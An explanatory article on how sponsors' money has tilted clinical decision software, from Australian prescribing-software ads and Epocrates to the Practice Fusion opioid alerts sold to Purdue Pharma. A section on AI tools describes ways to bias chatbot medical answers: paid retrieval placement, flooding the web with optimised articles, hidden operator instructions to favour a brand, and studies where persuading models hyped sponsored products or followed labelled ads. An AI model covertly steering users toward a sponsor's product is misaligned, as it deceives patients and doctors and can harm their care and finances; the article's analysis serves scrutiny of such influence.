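# Sponsored medical AI and the history of industry-funded clinical decision tools

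## How can a company's money shape the advice that clinical software gives?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a reminder that a vaccination is due, or a list of treatments for the diagnosis just entered. The hospital or practice that uses the software often pays for it, but drug makers, insurers and other companies have also paid as sponsors. A sponsor is a company that pays for a tool, or for a place in it, and gains if doctors or patients choose certain treatments. The advice has a commercial tilt when a company's interest, rather than the patient's needs, shifts which option the tool recommends or makes easy to choose.

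The best-known case is the opioid alert that Practice Fusion, a maker of medical-records software, built for the drug company Purdue Pharma. The same question now arises for AI chatbots, which both patients and doctors consult. According to EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition*, four in ten Americans who look things up with AI tools use them to research medicines.

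### The software and the companies around it

Most decision support reaches the doctor inside an electronic health record (EHR), the software a practice uses to keep patients' records and, usually, to write prescriptions. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government page, lists the typical contents: diagnoses, medications, allergies, test results, progress notes, insurance and billing details. Before the doctor has decided anything, software can use this information to identify patients who might take a given product.

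The advice comes in several forms. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, another federal page, separates passive support from active support. Passive support includes order sets, which are ready-made bundles of tests and drugs for a condition. Active support consists of rules and alerts that usually appear as the doctor enters an order. An alert fires when the record meets conditions that somebody wrote in advance, for example that the patient has diabetes and the record shows no kidney test in the past year.

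Detailing is a manufacturer's promotion of drugs to individual prescribers, traditionally through a sales representative who visits the surgery and now also through software. Bhadraj and Mangalasserri (2026), in *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, reviewed 23 studies and policy documents and found that doctors exposed to detailing are more likely to start prescribing a branded drug, though theirs is a scoping review, which maps associations and does not establish causes. They also describe the representative's basic problem, which is that the visit is short and the doctor has to remember the brand until a patient with the right diagnosis comes in.

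Insurers exert their influence through the formulary, the list of drugs that a plan covers, usually ranked in tiers by what the patient pays. Many have a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) draw up the list. PBMs run drug coverage for insurers and employers and negotiate rebates from manufacturers. The three largest managed 79% of US prescription claims in 2023, according to KFF's *What to Know About Pharmacy Benefit Managers (PBMs)* (2025). The manufacturer gives money back on each sale in exchange for a better place on the formulary. MACPAC's *Pharmacy Benefit Managers and Medicaid* (2026), a brief from the body that advises Congress on Medicaid, notes that preferred drugs typically face fewer hurdles such as prior authorization, where the insurer must approve a prescription before it will pay.

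So sponsors have different interests. A manufacturer wants its own product prescribed, an insurer generally wants the cheaper drug, and a pharmacy benefit manager may want the drug with the largest rebate. KFF points out that this can be the drug with the higher price.

### Why a prompt on the prescribing screen is worth paying for

A prompt that appears while the doctor is writing a prescription doesn't rely on the doctor's memory, as a sales representative's visit does. It can also change what the doctor orders without persuading them. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed 18 hospital studies of small changes to the way a screen presents choices. In one study, a hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a platelet transfusion, so it changed the test from optional to preselected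 on the order screen. Orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4%. They fell to 7.5% when the investigators switched the default back, so the rise presumably came from the default and not from a change in the doctors' opinion of the test.

All nine default changes in that review shifted ordering in the intended direction, though only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias. None of the nine changes promoted a sponsor's brand. Pop-up alerts have a poorer record, with clinicians overriding between 46% and 100% of them, depending on the study, largely because so many are irrelevant. Defaults also can't change the behavior of doctors who already do what the default suggests. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* found an immediate shift towards the national recommendations only at a site where few prescriptions had followed them before.

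A weak effect can still be valuable to a sponsor. Suppose an EHR handles a million prescribing decisions a year for some condition, a prompt shifts 2% of them to the sponsor's drug, and each extra prescription is worth $300 to the manufacturer. The prompt would produce 20,000 extra prescriptions, worth $6 million a year, even though 98 doctors in 100 might say it had no influence on them.

### Where the money can enter

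A company's money can influence clinical software's advice at eight points. This section illustrates each with a made-up product, Brand X, a blood-pressure pill that works about as well as two older rivals but costs more.

The most familiar method is for a company to advertise beside the advice. For example, the maker of Brand X buys a banner next to the prescribing window, and the list of recommended drugs stays unchanged.

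A sponsor can also pay to influence which alerts get built. For example, a software company might have time to write only five new alerts this year. Brand X's maker funds one for untreated high blood pressure, while an alert for missed kidney disease, which no company offers to fund, waits another year. The blood-pressure alert may be entirely correct, but the funding has still biased which conditions the software flags, and the record won't show the alert that was never written.

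A sponsor can also influence the conditions that trigger an alert. Suppose the guideline a practice follows recommends considering a drug at a reading of 140, but the sponsored alert fires at 130. The doctor sees a sensible message about a real patient and has no particular reason to ask who chose the threshold.

A fourth way to influence advice is through the wording, order and defaults of an option list. Brand X might appear first, already ticked and labelled "once daily", while its two rivals sit behind a link marked "other options". Hospitals use the same methods for their own purposes. *A Behavioral Economics–Electronic Health Record Module to Promote Appropriate Diabetes Management*, the plan for a trial in older adults, lists metformin first among the initial drugs for type 2 diabetes and leaves the others available. *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings*, a review,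 describes systems that fill in the generic drug by default and require extra steps to prescribe a brand. The same design would work just as well for a manufacturer if the brand were the default and the generic required the extra steps.

A company's money can also shape advice in three ways that are specific to AI tools and depend on how they work. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It learned what is likely from a very large body of writing and from further training on examples and ratings of answers. The company that runs the tool usually adds standing instructions before the user's question. Many medical tools also use retrieval, which fetches documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer.

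A sponsor can therefore influence the documents the tool retrieves. Brand X's maker pays for a favourable review article and then for its place among the first papers fetched whenever someone asks about blood pressure. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call this "paid visibility" and grant that it need not be harmful, since a deal with a scientific publisher could give a tool better sources. A company can also influence what a tool finds without such a deal. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, a commentary on eye care, describe how a firm could flood the internet with search-optimised articles and reviews until its product seems to have wide support. They argue that a reader of search results could at least compare the sources, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent summary. Consultants already sell help with this, though the existence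 of a market doesn't show that their services work. Artefact's *Health AI Assistants* advises drug makers to put their customers' most common questions to several AI tools and check whether the answers name their brand and cite their trial.

A more direct method is for the tool's operator to add an instruction that the user never sees, such as "Where several blood-pressure drugs are suitable, discuss Brand X first." *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), a paper on how advertisers might compete for a place in AI answers, uses a similar prompt, with instructions to name the advertiser exactly once and to connect answer and advertisement "very naturally". A model instructed to sell a product can also do so largely without lying. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which models told to persuade used superlatives and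 emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, which they described with more hedging. Outright fabrication was only 3 points more common for the sponsored books.

A model's training text can lead it to favour a company's product even without a sponsorship contract. If ten years of press releases, patient forums and news coverage mention Brand X far more often than its rivals, training on that text can lead the model to name Brand X first. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports a study in which five models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Wu and Bao describe a slower route, in which a company trains its next model on users' reactions to answers that contained advertising. The preference may then persist after the advertising label, and perhaps the sponsor,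 is gone.

Finally, a company's money can shape where the link or booking button after the answer leads. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell a patient to have a high reading checked, but the button below opens an online clinic that is funded by Brand X's maker and prescribes little besides Brand X.

### Advertisements beside an answer and advertisements inside it

Wu and Bao distinguish between static and generative advertisements, and most of these cases fit one type or the other. A static advertisement is fixed content that appears next to the tool's output and does not affect it, while a generative advertisement changes the output. In their notation, a question *x* and a set of information *z* produce an answer *y*, where *z* may include the model's own knowledge, retrieved documents and the results of any tools it used. The sponsor's material is part of *z* only in the generative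 case. The distinction also applies to older software, where the banner for Brand X is static and the alert that fires at 130 is part of the advice.

OpenAI's advertisements in ChatGPT are meant to be static. Crossman and colleagues report that the company began testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to their report, the ads are labelled and kept separate from the main answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes.

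A user cannot tell from the screen whether an advertisement reaches the model. If the software passes the advertisement's text to the model along with the question, that text is part of the model's input, even if a label or a separate box identifies it to the reader as an advertisement. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that experimenters found that, across 12 models, a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

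### Wrong, tilted or sound

Knowing that a sponsor paid does not settle whether the advice is bad, and three outcomes are possible.

The advice may be wrong. For example, the tool may recommend Brand X to a patient whose kidney disease rules it out. The harm can be severe, but a single case is enough to show the error because a guideline, a pharmacist or the drug's label contradicts the tool.

Advice may also be sponsored and sound. For example, Brand X's maker pays for a reminder to measure blood pressure in adults with no recent reading. The reminder follows the guideline and names no drug. An independent committee might have built the same thing, and the patient has lost nothing. The payment could still be a kickback, which is anything of value given or taken in return for recommending or ordering a product or service. Kickbacks are a crime in the US when a federal health programme may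 pay for the product or service.

A middle case is advice that picks the sponsor's product from among several acceptable ones. For example, three blood-pressure pills would all be suitable, and the tool recommends the sponsor's Brand X. This outcome is the hardest to see because nothing in the answer is false. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on misleading AI output, describes advertising inside neutral-seeming answers as "not being inaccurate" yet difficult to falsify. Reviewers could check every recommendation against the guideline and pass them all. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the drug-advertisement experiment, notes that the advertisements moved choices between acceptable options, so the answers gave no cause for alarm.

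Even careful design rules can miss this influence. Wu and Bao propose, among other rules, that an answer with advertising should represent the sponsor's material accurately and be at least some set fraction as useful as the answer without advertising. If that fraction is set at 100% and usefulness is measured by whether the drug suits the patient, an answer recommending Brand X still passes every time.

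Detecting the bias requires comparing the tool's advice with the advice it would have given without the money, and a doctor with one patient never sees that comparison. Suppose an unsponsored tool would name each of the three pills a third of the time, and the sponsored version names Brand X in 45% of cases. An auditor who ran separate batches of cases through the two versions would need about 270 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A paired test, in which the auditor runs the same case twice with one thing changed, such as the presence of an advertisement, and compares the answers, is usually more efficient. Either test requires access to both versions, and the company that sells the tool may be the only one that has it. The patients who get Brand X, or their insurers, pay the higher price for a pill that works about as well as the other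 two.

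## How did drug advertising enter doctors' software before AI models?

Drug companies began paying for advertising space in doctors' software in the mid-1990s. At the time, most Australian GPs still wrote prescriptions by hand, and the firms that made medical software struggled to earn a living from it. The advertising was open, and many doctors put up with it because the software was cheap.

### Medical Director

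Frank Pyefinch, a GP in Queensland, wrote a program called Medical Director to print his prescriptions and began selling it in September 1992. Stephenson, the GP who first tested the program, recalls in the memoir *The Medical Director Desktop Program* that a drug-marketing company approached Pyefinch in 1994 and its representative suggested putting advertisements in it. A trial disk went out to 1,200 doctors to see whether they would accept this. Stephenson, admittedly an enthusiast, remembers the response as very favourable.

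The vendor then sent every GP in the country a full working copy, according to *The effect of advertising in clinical software on general practitioners’ prescribing behaviour* (Henderson, Miller and colleagues, 2008). The timing was good because the government began paying practices to computerise in 1999. The share of GPs who prescribed by computer rose from about 50% that year to more than 90% in 2004. In *Looking back on digital health and innovation in Australian general practice*, Mohan, Hosking and Foo (2026) credit the free, advertising-funded program with part of that rise, along with the government's money and hands-on training.

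Nolan explains in *Pharmaceutical advertising in clinical software* that vendors wanted advertising income because they had so few users. They could raise prices, stop improving the product or find money elsewhere. When Nolan wrote, two of the three main prescribing packages carried drug advertisements. One showed a full-screen advertisement after the doctor pressed "print". The other showed advertisements in a box in the corner of the drug-selection screen, changing them several times a minute.

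By 2005 Medical Director was the only Australian software package with drug advertisements, and it dominated the market. Digital Health's *Call for drug ad ban in Australian prescribing software* (2005) reported that its owner, Health Communication Network, counted more than 16,000 doctors as users, including 85% of GPs with computers. Henderson and colleagues found a lower share, 63%, in an independent sample of 1,222 GPs that included those without computers.

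Advertising in the program was inexpensive. In late 2003, a full-screen advertisement cost A$7,380 a month and a small strip cost A$4,768. With 16,000 users, the full-screen advertisement cost less than 50 cents per doctor per month, so a manufacturer needed few extra prescriptions to recover its money.

### What the 2005 analysis found

In early 2005, Harvey, Vitry and colleagues searched every clinical function of Medical Director version 2.81 for advertisements (*Pharmaceutical advertisements in prescribing software*, 2005). They also used a viewer supplied with the program to look through its advertisement database, which held most of the advertisements a doctor would see. They counted advertisements as different if they varied in size, animation or information. Three reviewers independently checked each one against the code of conduct of Medicines Australia, the trade body for makers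 of branded drugs.

Advertisements appeared in 24 clinical functions. GPs saw them when choosing a drug, but also when recording blood pressure, ordering a scan, calculating cardiovascular risk, examining a patient's mental state or opening a leaflet to show the patient. The viewer displayed 79 different advertisements for 41 prescription products from 17 companies. Twenty were large still images and 59 were banners, of which 23 were animated.

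Sixty of the 79 advertisements made a promotional claim, so the code required the company to include further information, such as whether the public drug scheme subsidised the product. The reviewers judged that 57 of the 60 broke at least one of these requirements. This 95% became the headline figure, but it mostly measures missing information, and the reviewers gave no credit for statements that appeared beside an advertisement rather than within it. Ruff and Haikal-Mukhtar (2005), in *Doctors, drugs, information and ethics*, an editorial that supported a ban, called some of the criteria subjective, including legibility. At least one reviewer found the drug's generic name illegible in 44 of the 79 advertisements.

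Harvey and colleagues did not check every claim for accuracy, but they listed several that troubled them. An advertisement for the painkiller Celebrex said a large body of evidence showed no significant increase in cardiovascular risk, although Australia's medicines regulator had warned that the drug might raise that risk. Another said the eye drop Patanol was safer and more effective than a steroid, but the reviewers could find no trial comparing the two.

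*Thumbs down for pill pop-ups* (Dearne, 2005) reports that Medicines Australia, the drug industry body, conceded that its own committee had found a number of advertisements that did not fully comply. Medicines Australia said it had directed members to change them, and that some companies had wrongly assumed a small banner didn't need the full information.

Penalties were light. Ruff and Haikal-Mukhtar report that the committee imposed 12 fines in 2003–04, for breaches of all kinds, averaging A$17,083. Three months of full-screen advertising in Medical Director cost more, at A$19,557. The code applied only to drug companies, not to the software vendor that sold the advertising space.

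### Matching the advertisement to the task

An advertisement that appears only when the doctor opens a relevant tool is closer to the decision than a banner that rotates at random, which resembles a magazine advertisement. Nolan reports that earlier versions of some packages had linked advertisements to the patient's condition or the class of drug, but that the two packages still carrying advertisements no longer did this. Some matching had returned by 2005. Henderson and colleagues found that the only two advertisements in Medical Director's cardiovascular monitor were for Micardis and Norvasc, both blood-pressure drugs. According to Harvey, quoted by Dearne, advertisers paid more for "exclusive" positions of this kind.

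The code already barred companies from arranging a trigger that presented their own product preferentially "in a way that would directly influence a prescriber's choice". Henderson and colleagues thought the matched advertisements arguably broke that rule. A company could reply that the advertisements were static and did not change the program's list of drugs.

### What GPs argued

In December 2004, Harvey proposed a ban on drug advertising in doctors' software, in a post to an email list for GPs interested in computing. Twenty-nine people, mostly GPs, replied with 174 messages over four weeks. Because they chose to take part and were keener on computers than most doctors, their replies show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view was among doctors.

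Few defended the advertisements outright. Some contributors said that a competent doctor weighs several sources and is not swayed by a banner, while others thought this was self-flattery. Harvey and colleagues quote one GP who had never met a colleague who admitted to being influenced, "just annoyed". Several contributors argued that drug companies review their advertising budgets closely and would not keep paying for something useless, but companies can misjudge their advertising too. Henderson and colleagues later found little sign that the advertisements changed prescribing, though they could not rule out a small, profitable effect.

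The more practical worry was cost. Opponents of a ban expected Medical Director's price to rise without its sponsors, and thought most GPs would pay the increase rather than switch. Supporters answered that good software without advertising already sold for a similar price. They seem to have been right, at least by 2008, when Henderson and colleagues found at least two comparable ad-free packages at about the same price. Switching was still hard because there was no common standard for moving patients' records between programs. One doctor described a week or two of adjustment and no lost data, while another had a partner who resented the change.

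One writer recalled in a message that the government had stopped Medical Director from automatically ticking a box marked "brand substitution not permitted", which tells the pharmacist not to supply a cheaper equivalent. If the recollection is accurate, the program had for a time favoured brands through a default, which was potentially more powerful than any banner. The writer did not link the default to a sponsor.

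### How the advertisements ended

The vendor acted first, in August 2005, by releasing a version without the full-screen advertisements that had appeared during printing. Harvey called the change cosmetic because the doctor has already chosen the drug by the time a prescription prints.

The industry then tightened its code in two steps. Edition 15 still allowed advertisements in prescribing software, but not in the parts a doctor might use in discussion with a patient. Edition 16 barred them from every part. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, authorised that edition in December 2009, and Medicines Australia's *Industry embraces tougher Code of Conduct* gives 1 January 2010 as its start date. Membership of Medicines Australia is voluntary, but the ACCC noted that the medicines regulator's approval letter for each prescription drug required its promotion to follow the code, whether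 or not the company was a member.

Medicines Australia's current *Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps the ban. Under *Section 2*, companies should not place advertisements or promotional statements in prescribing software, but they may pay for "non-promotional medical education", patient leaflets and support programmes. So a manufacturer can still fund material about the disease its drug treats, and the rule depends on someone correctly judging what counts as promotion.

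Practice varied in other countries. A British Medical Association representative told Digital Health in 2005 that the common UK systems carried no drug advertisements. In Ireland, Medical Independent reported that Mark Murphy, a Dublin GP, later complained about an advertisement inside the electronic record suggesting that he prescribe a different product.

### Epocrates and the electronic sales visit

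In the United States, the main early example was a drug reference that became Epocrates. Jeff Tangney began giving it away in 1998 for the Palm handheld computer, and 100,000 doctors downloaded it in the first year, according to Xconomy's *Epocrates, Mobile App Developer Since Palm Days, Preps for IPO* (2011). Doctors could look up a drug while the patient was in the room, and in a 2008 share prospectus Epocrates described itself as a provider of "decision support tools".

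Most Epocrates users paid nothing, and the share with a paid subscription fell from 15% to 13% in the year to September 2011, according to MobiHealthNews' *Epocrates added 40,000 physicians to its user base*. In its annual report for 2011, Epocrates attributed about 60% of its revenue to services that let healthcare companies communicate with its users, another 20% to market research it recruited users for, and the remaining 20% to subscriptions.

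Epocrates, a drug reference app, showed doctors sponsors' messages called DocAlerts before they reached the reference itself. The New York Times' *The Epocrates App Provides Drug Information, and Drug Ads* (2011) describes a Massachusetts psychiatrist who had to click past three of them, on hypertension, bipolar disorder and migraine, before looking anything up. Two were marked as paid for by drug companies.

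Epocrates also sold electronic detailing. Manufacturers paid to add patient leaflets and contact details to a drug's entry, so that a doctor reading it could ask the manufacturer a question or request samples. Xconomy reports that Epocrates called this its "virtual representative service" and recommended it to manufacturers that were cutting their sales forces. Epocrates also planned a virtual sales representative for doctors who refused to see human ones. By then Practice Fusion was offering American practices an entire record system for free, which Aller and Weiner (2007), in *Newsbytes*, describe as funded by advertising.

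The sales pitch has changed little. In *Your digital advertising deserves maximum impact*, Epocrates tells advertisers that 92% of prescribers have changed a prescribing decision because of information in the app. That gives advertisers a reason to want a message in the app, but it isn't evidence that the messages work, because a doctor who looks up an interaction and switches to a safer drug would count towards the 92%.

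### Prescription records and Sorrell v. IMS Health

Manufacturers could also find out what individual doctors prescribed. American pharmacies record the prescriber's name with each prescription they fill. Data companies such as IMS Health bought these records with the patients' names removed, compiled reports on individual prescribers and leased the reports to manufacturers. Sales representatives could then see which doctors favoured a rival's drug, plan their visits accordingly, and check later whether the doctors' prescribing had changed.

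In 2007, Vermont passed a law that barred pharmacies, insurers and similar businesses from selling records that identified a prescriber, or allowing their use in marketing, without the prescriber's consent. It also barred manufacturers from using the records to market drugs without that consent. Data companies and an association of drug manufacturers sued, and in June 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three in Sorrell v. IMS Health.

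Justice Anthony Kennedy based his majority opinion on the fact that researchers, insurers and Vermont's own programme for teaching doctors about cheaper drugs could still obtain the same records. The law therefore singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one kind of speaker, the manufacturer, so Vermont needed a strong justification under the First Amendment. The state argued that the law protected doctors' privacy, but the majority thought it did little to protect privacy because it kept the records from marketers and few others. Vermont also wanted to lower drug spending and improve care. Kennedy replied that a state may not pursue those aims by restricting truthful speech on the grounds that doctors find it persuasive.

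Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, considered Vermont's law ordinary regulation of commerce. He argued that pharmacies collect these records because governments require it, and that limiting a commercial use of them restricts speech only modestly. The majority left room for a broader privacy law that allowed disclosure in only a few narrow circumstances, but held that Vermont could not let the data circulate widely while denying it to drug companies' sales forces.

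### What doctors could see

Both products made some of their funding visible. Doctors could recognise the advertisements in Medical Director as advertisements, even where the generic name was too small to read. Epocrates messages that companies had paid for could carry a notice saying so, and Epocrates' *Terms of Use* mention "sponsored programming" among the things members receive.

Doctors had a harder time finding out why they saw a particular message, because a notice naming the company that paid for it doesn't explain why it was selected. A GP who saw Micardis in the cardiovascular monitor couldn't tell from the banner whether the drug's maker had bought an exclusive position. A month after the Sorrell decision, The New York Times reported that Epocrates could select messages using each doctor's searches and prescription history. Two doctors looking up the same drug might therefore see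 different sponsors first.

Patient privacy was a separate concern. Dearne reports that Australia's privacy commissioner investigated a complaint that doctors might have improperly disclosed patient information through Medical Director to CAMM Pacific, a market-research firm, and that the software's vendor and the firm stopped working together three months later.

Manufacturers could also judge better than doctors whether the advertising worked. A company that bought messages and prescription data could compare a doctor's prescribing before and after a campaign. The doctor would have needed a record of every message they saw and every drug they prescribed to make the same comparison.

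## What did Practice Fusion sell to Purdue Pharma?

Practice Fusion sold Purdue Pharma a set of alerts that prompted doctors to measure a patient's pain and then pick a treatment from a list that included opioids. Purdue paid $959,700 for them out of its marketing budgets. The alerts looked like ordinary medical advice from the software, whereas a GP who saw a banner in Medical Director knew it was an advertisement.

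The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal that deferred its prosecution. Prosecutors also filed a charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which quotes more of Purdue's internal emails and includes some allegations beyond what Practice Fusion admitted. Both documents call the drug company "Pharma Co. X". Insurance Journal's *Opioid Kickback Probe Cites OxyContin Maker Purdue Pharma* (2020) reports that Reuters's sources identified the company as Purdue, and Purdue confirmed this by pleading guilty later that year.

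### From abuse screening to sales

Practice Fusion needed sponsors because its record system was free. A co-founder said in 2017 that about 32,000 practices used it and about 100,000 people logged in every day (Mann, 2020). Drug companies could advertise in the system and sponsor alerts that drew on the patient's file. Merck, for example, paid for alerts to doctors when a patient was due for vaccines (Seven Days, 2020).

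Purdue sold three branded extended-release opioids: OxyContin, Butrans and Hysingla. An extended-release opioid enters the blood over many hours, while an immediate-release one acts faster and wears off sooner. When talks began in autumn 2013, the two companies discussed using the record system to judge which patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, partly by checking for a history of substance abuse. They never built that tool. The *Statement of Facts* gives no reason, but the tool would have ruled out some patients, and it's hard to see how that would have helped Purdue's marketers.

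In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee warned a sales colleague by email that sponsored alerts differed from banner advertisements because a sponsor's influence on clinical decisions "has legal implications". The next month Practice Fusion sent Purdue news stories about its sponsored vaccine alerts. According to the *Information*, a Purdue employee forwarded one to the chief executive, who replied, "The key is understanding how it grows or protects scripts [prescriptions]".

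By March 2015, Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant to prescribe high doses. Purdue was therefore considering showing doctors pain assessments at every visit and before every prescription.

### The forecast that stayed out of the proposal

Practice Fusion made its first full pitch at Purdue's headquarters on 31 March 2015. In its slides, it promised a pain alert "based on" the "brand objectives" of the three opioids. Those objectives included reaching patients who had never taken an opioid and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and earned Purdue less money.

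A Practice Fusion employee then modeled what the alert would be worth. A version from April 2015 forecast 2,777 additional patients and between $8.46 million and $11.28 million in additional revenue, or roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per added patient. An earlier email listed the sources of value: keeping patients on a consistent dose for two years, moving them from immediate-release to extended-release drugs, and adding patients new to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion estimated Purdue's return at 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost, which implies a price of about $1.45 million. The model was therefore presumably based on a more expensive programme than the one Purdue eventually bought.

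Practice Fusion has admitted it knew that it was unlawful to sell an alert on the basis of its expected return on investment (ROI). Its staff left the forecast out of written material and presented it orally. "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," one wrote on 23 April. Another was pleased that the final slides would let the presenters "voice over" the commercial impact. An email on 29 April described the goal as "to sell it as a study", with money from Purdue's commercial side to make the deal work. In May an employee asked a colleague for the pricing model "without saying ROI", then asked, with a winking face, for "the ROI spreadsheet".

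Practice Fusion went back to Purdue on 1 September 2015 and asked for about $1 million. Marketing staff for all three opioid brands attended the meeting. The proposal included a research study, but an internal email the next day reported that the Purdue managers had no interest in it: "For them, this was all about marketing." The employee who had given the legal warning in 2014 passed the slides on, noting that "marketing folks were in the room instead of outcomes" (the people who study results in patients), and asked the recipient not to share them. The sale went ahead.

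The *Information* includes Purdue's own forecasts. An internal summary estimated that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that Purdue would get back twice its outlay. A later calculation lowered the return to 1.31 times the outlay. The *Information* doesn't explain why eight times as many patients as in Practice Fusion's model would bring a much smaller return. Purdue's summary defined success as an increase in prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The three brands split the cost equally.

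### A contract that disclaimed promotion

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $144,600 for a "Retrospective Analysis" and $815,100 for work on the alerts. The companies also agreed that the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines and would "not encourage the prescribing or utilization" of any specific Purdue product.

Notes from the first design call, however, defined success as "increased prescriptions" for Purdue's drugs, followed by the word "APPROPRIATELY". In May, a Practice Fusion employee complained that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift" (more prescriptions) as the main objective.

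Purdue's marketers also helped design the alert. In January 2016 Purdue's director of eMarketing, who was not a physician, proposed a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid (ERO), thinking it would prompt them to reassess the treatment at a later visit. According to the *Information*, Purdue's head of marketing wanted to see a mock-up before approving the project, and the director suggested showing him one "with ERO message added". A Practice Fusion salesperson revised the draft accordingly. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

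In a list of concerns dated April 2016, a Purdue physician wrote that the pain questionnaire in the alert "can increase ERO use" and that the company "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

### One patient and three alerts

The alerts went live on or about 6 July 2016. Suppose Anna, who is 45 and has never taken an opioid, sees her doctor that September about a sprained ankle. An alert prompts the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10, and Anna says 5. The doctor suggests ibuprofen, and the ankle heals.

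In November Anna comes back with a strained shoulder and rates her pain 4. This is her second score of 4 or more within three months, so another alert suggests that the doctor take a Brief Pain Inventory. This questionnaire covers her current pain, her average, worst and least pain over the past 24 hours, and how pain affects her life. Anna's two injuries are unrelated, but the alert's conditions don't distinguish between separate injuries and one lasting pain.

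The same two scores trigger an alert to create a follow-up plan. The alert would also have appeared if Anna had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. The doctor opens an alphabetical drop-down list of ten entries, including non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy and similar treatments, biofeedback, surgery, referral to a pain specialist, and a note that the pain has resolved. The seventh is "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The list doesn't indicate which entries would suit Anna. Choosing one adds it to her care plan, but the doctor would still have to write any prescription.

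Anna's doctor will very likely choose ibuprofen again, but Purdue could profit even if nearly every doctor did the same. The alerts had fired for 7.5 million patients by the end of November 2016, and the forecast gain of 2,777 patients is about one in every 2,700 of them.

### The guideline, the label and the quality measure

Extended-release opioids would have been a poor choice for Anna by the standards of the time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain on 15 March 2016, almost four months before the launch. The CDC preferred other treatments to opioids, and when doctors did start an opioid, it recommended an immediate-release one at the lowest effective dose. It reserved extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids every day for at least a week. Staff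 at both companies read the guideline while designing the alerts but incorporated none of these recommendations.

The label the Food and Drug Administration had approved for Purdue's leading opioid was similarly narrow. It covered pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment when the alternatives were inadequate. It also limited prescribing to clinicians who knew how to use potent opioids for chronic pain. The drop-down list offered the drugs for moderate pain, regardless of the doctor's training or whether the patient had tried anything else.

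The companies took most of the list from a 2016 article on opioid abuse in the New England Journal of Medicine. The article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain, and it listed extended-release formulations among the risk factors for overdose. Purdue asked for the article's treatments plus opioids. The companies also left out the article's recommendations for reducing misuse, such as questionnaires that identify patients with a substance-use disorder, although they had discussed something similar in 2013.

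Finally, the contract tied the alerts to Clinical Quality Measure 131, a federal measure of doctors' performance. Under that measure, a doctor should record a follow-up plan whenever a standard assessment finds pain. Anna's doctor should have made a plan for her ankle in September, but the software didn't prompt for one until November. This mismatch weakens the claim that the alerts existed to help doctors meet the measure. It didn't obviously help Purdue, though, because an alert that followed the measure would have shown the list more often.

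### Why the screen looked harmless

A doctor would have found nothing false in the list. Opioids are a treatment for pain, some are extended-release, and alphabetical order gives no drug an obvious advantage. The list named no Purdue product, but by its own account Purdue held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it still stood to gain most from any growth in branded sales.

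The bias came from how the companies designed the alert. They built a prompt to treat pain instead of a screen for abuse, and they set its conditions so that a patient with two minor injuries would qualify. They listed a drug that the CDC reserved for a small group of patients on the same level as physical therapy, and they did not say who should have it.

The alerts' conflict with the CDC guideline was easier to catch than a bias towards one of several equally suitable pills. A pain specialist with both the guideline and the alerts' trigger conditions could have spotted it in an afternoon, but a doctor in the middle of an appointment saw only the resulting alert.

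### What the companies learned after the launch

Practice Fusion reported its early results at Purdue's headquarters on 14 December 2016. By the end of November, the alerts had fired during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 healthcare providers. Practice Fusion told Purdue that since the launch there had been "a general shift toward EROs from IROs", meaning toward extended-release opioids from immediate-release ones. The shift was largest in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. Emergency doctors treat many short-lived injuries, which the label for Purdue's leading opioid did not cover.

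The same presentation compared changes in patients' pain scores under five kinds of drug. Scores fell for only 39.2% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share of the five. By the counts on the slide, the share was 42.0% for adjuvant drugs, such as creams and antispasmodics, and 47.3% for COX-2 inhibitors, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs.

Doctors tend to give extended-release opioids to patients whose pain is already severe and persistent, so these figures don't show that the drugs work less well. Among patients with chronic pain, the gap with adjuvant drugs disappeared, with about 40% improving on either and adjuvant drugs last by a fraction of a point. COX-2 inhibitors still did best, at 47.7%, though that group had only 111 patients. Even so, the data gave the companies no medical reason to want more extended-release opioid prescriptions, but they kept the alerts running.

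A Purdue lawyer at the meeting said that Purdue had not done a proper legal review of the alerts, and considered pausing them. Purdue then asked for documents for the review, and Practice Fusion supplied a set that did not explain the programme's commercial purpose. The alerts continued until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times in all.

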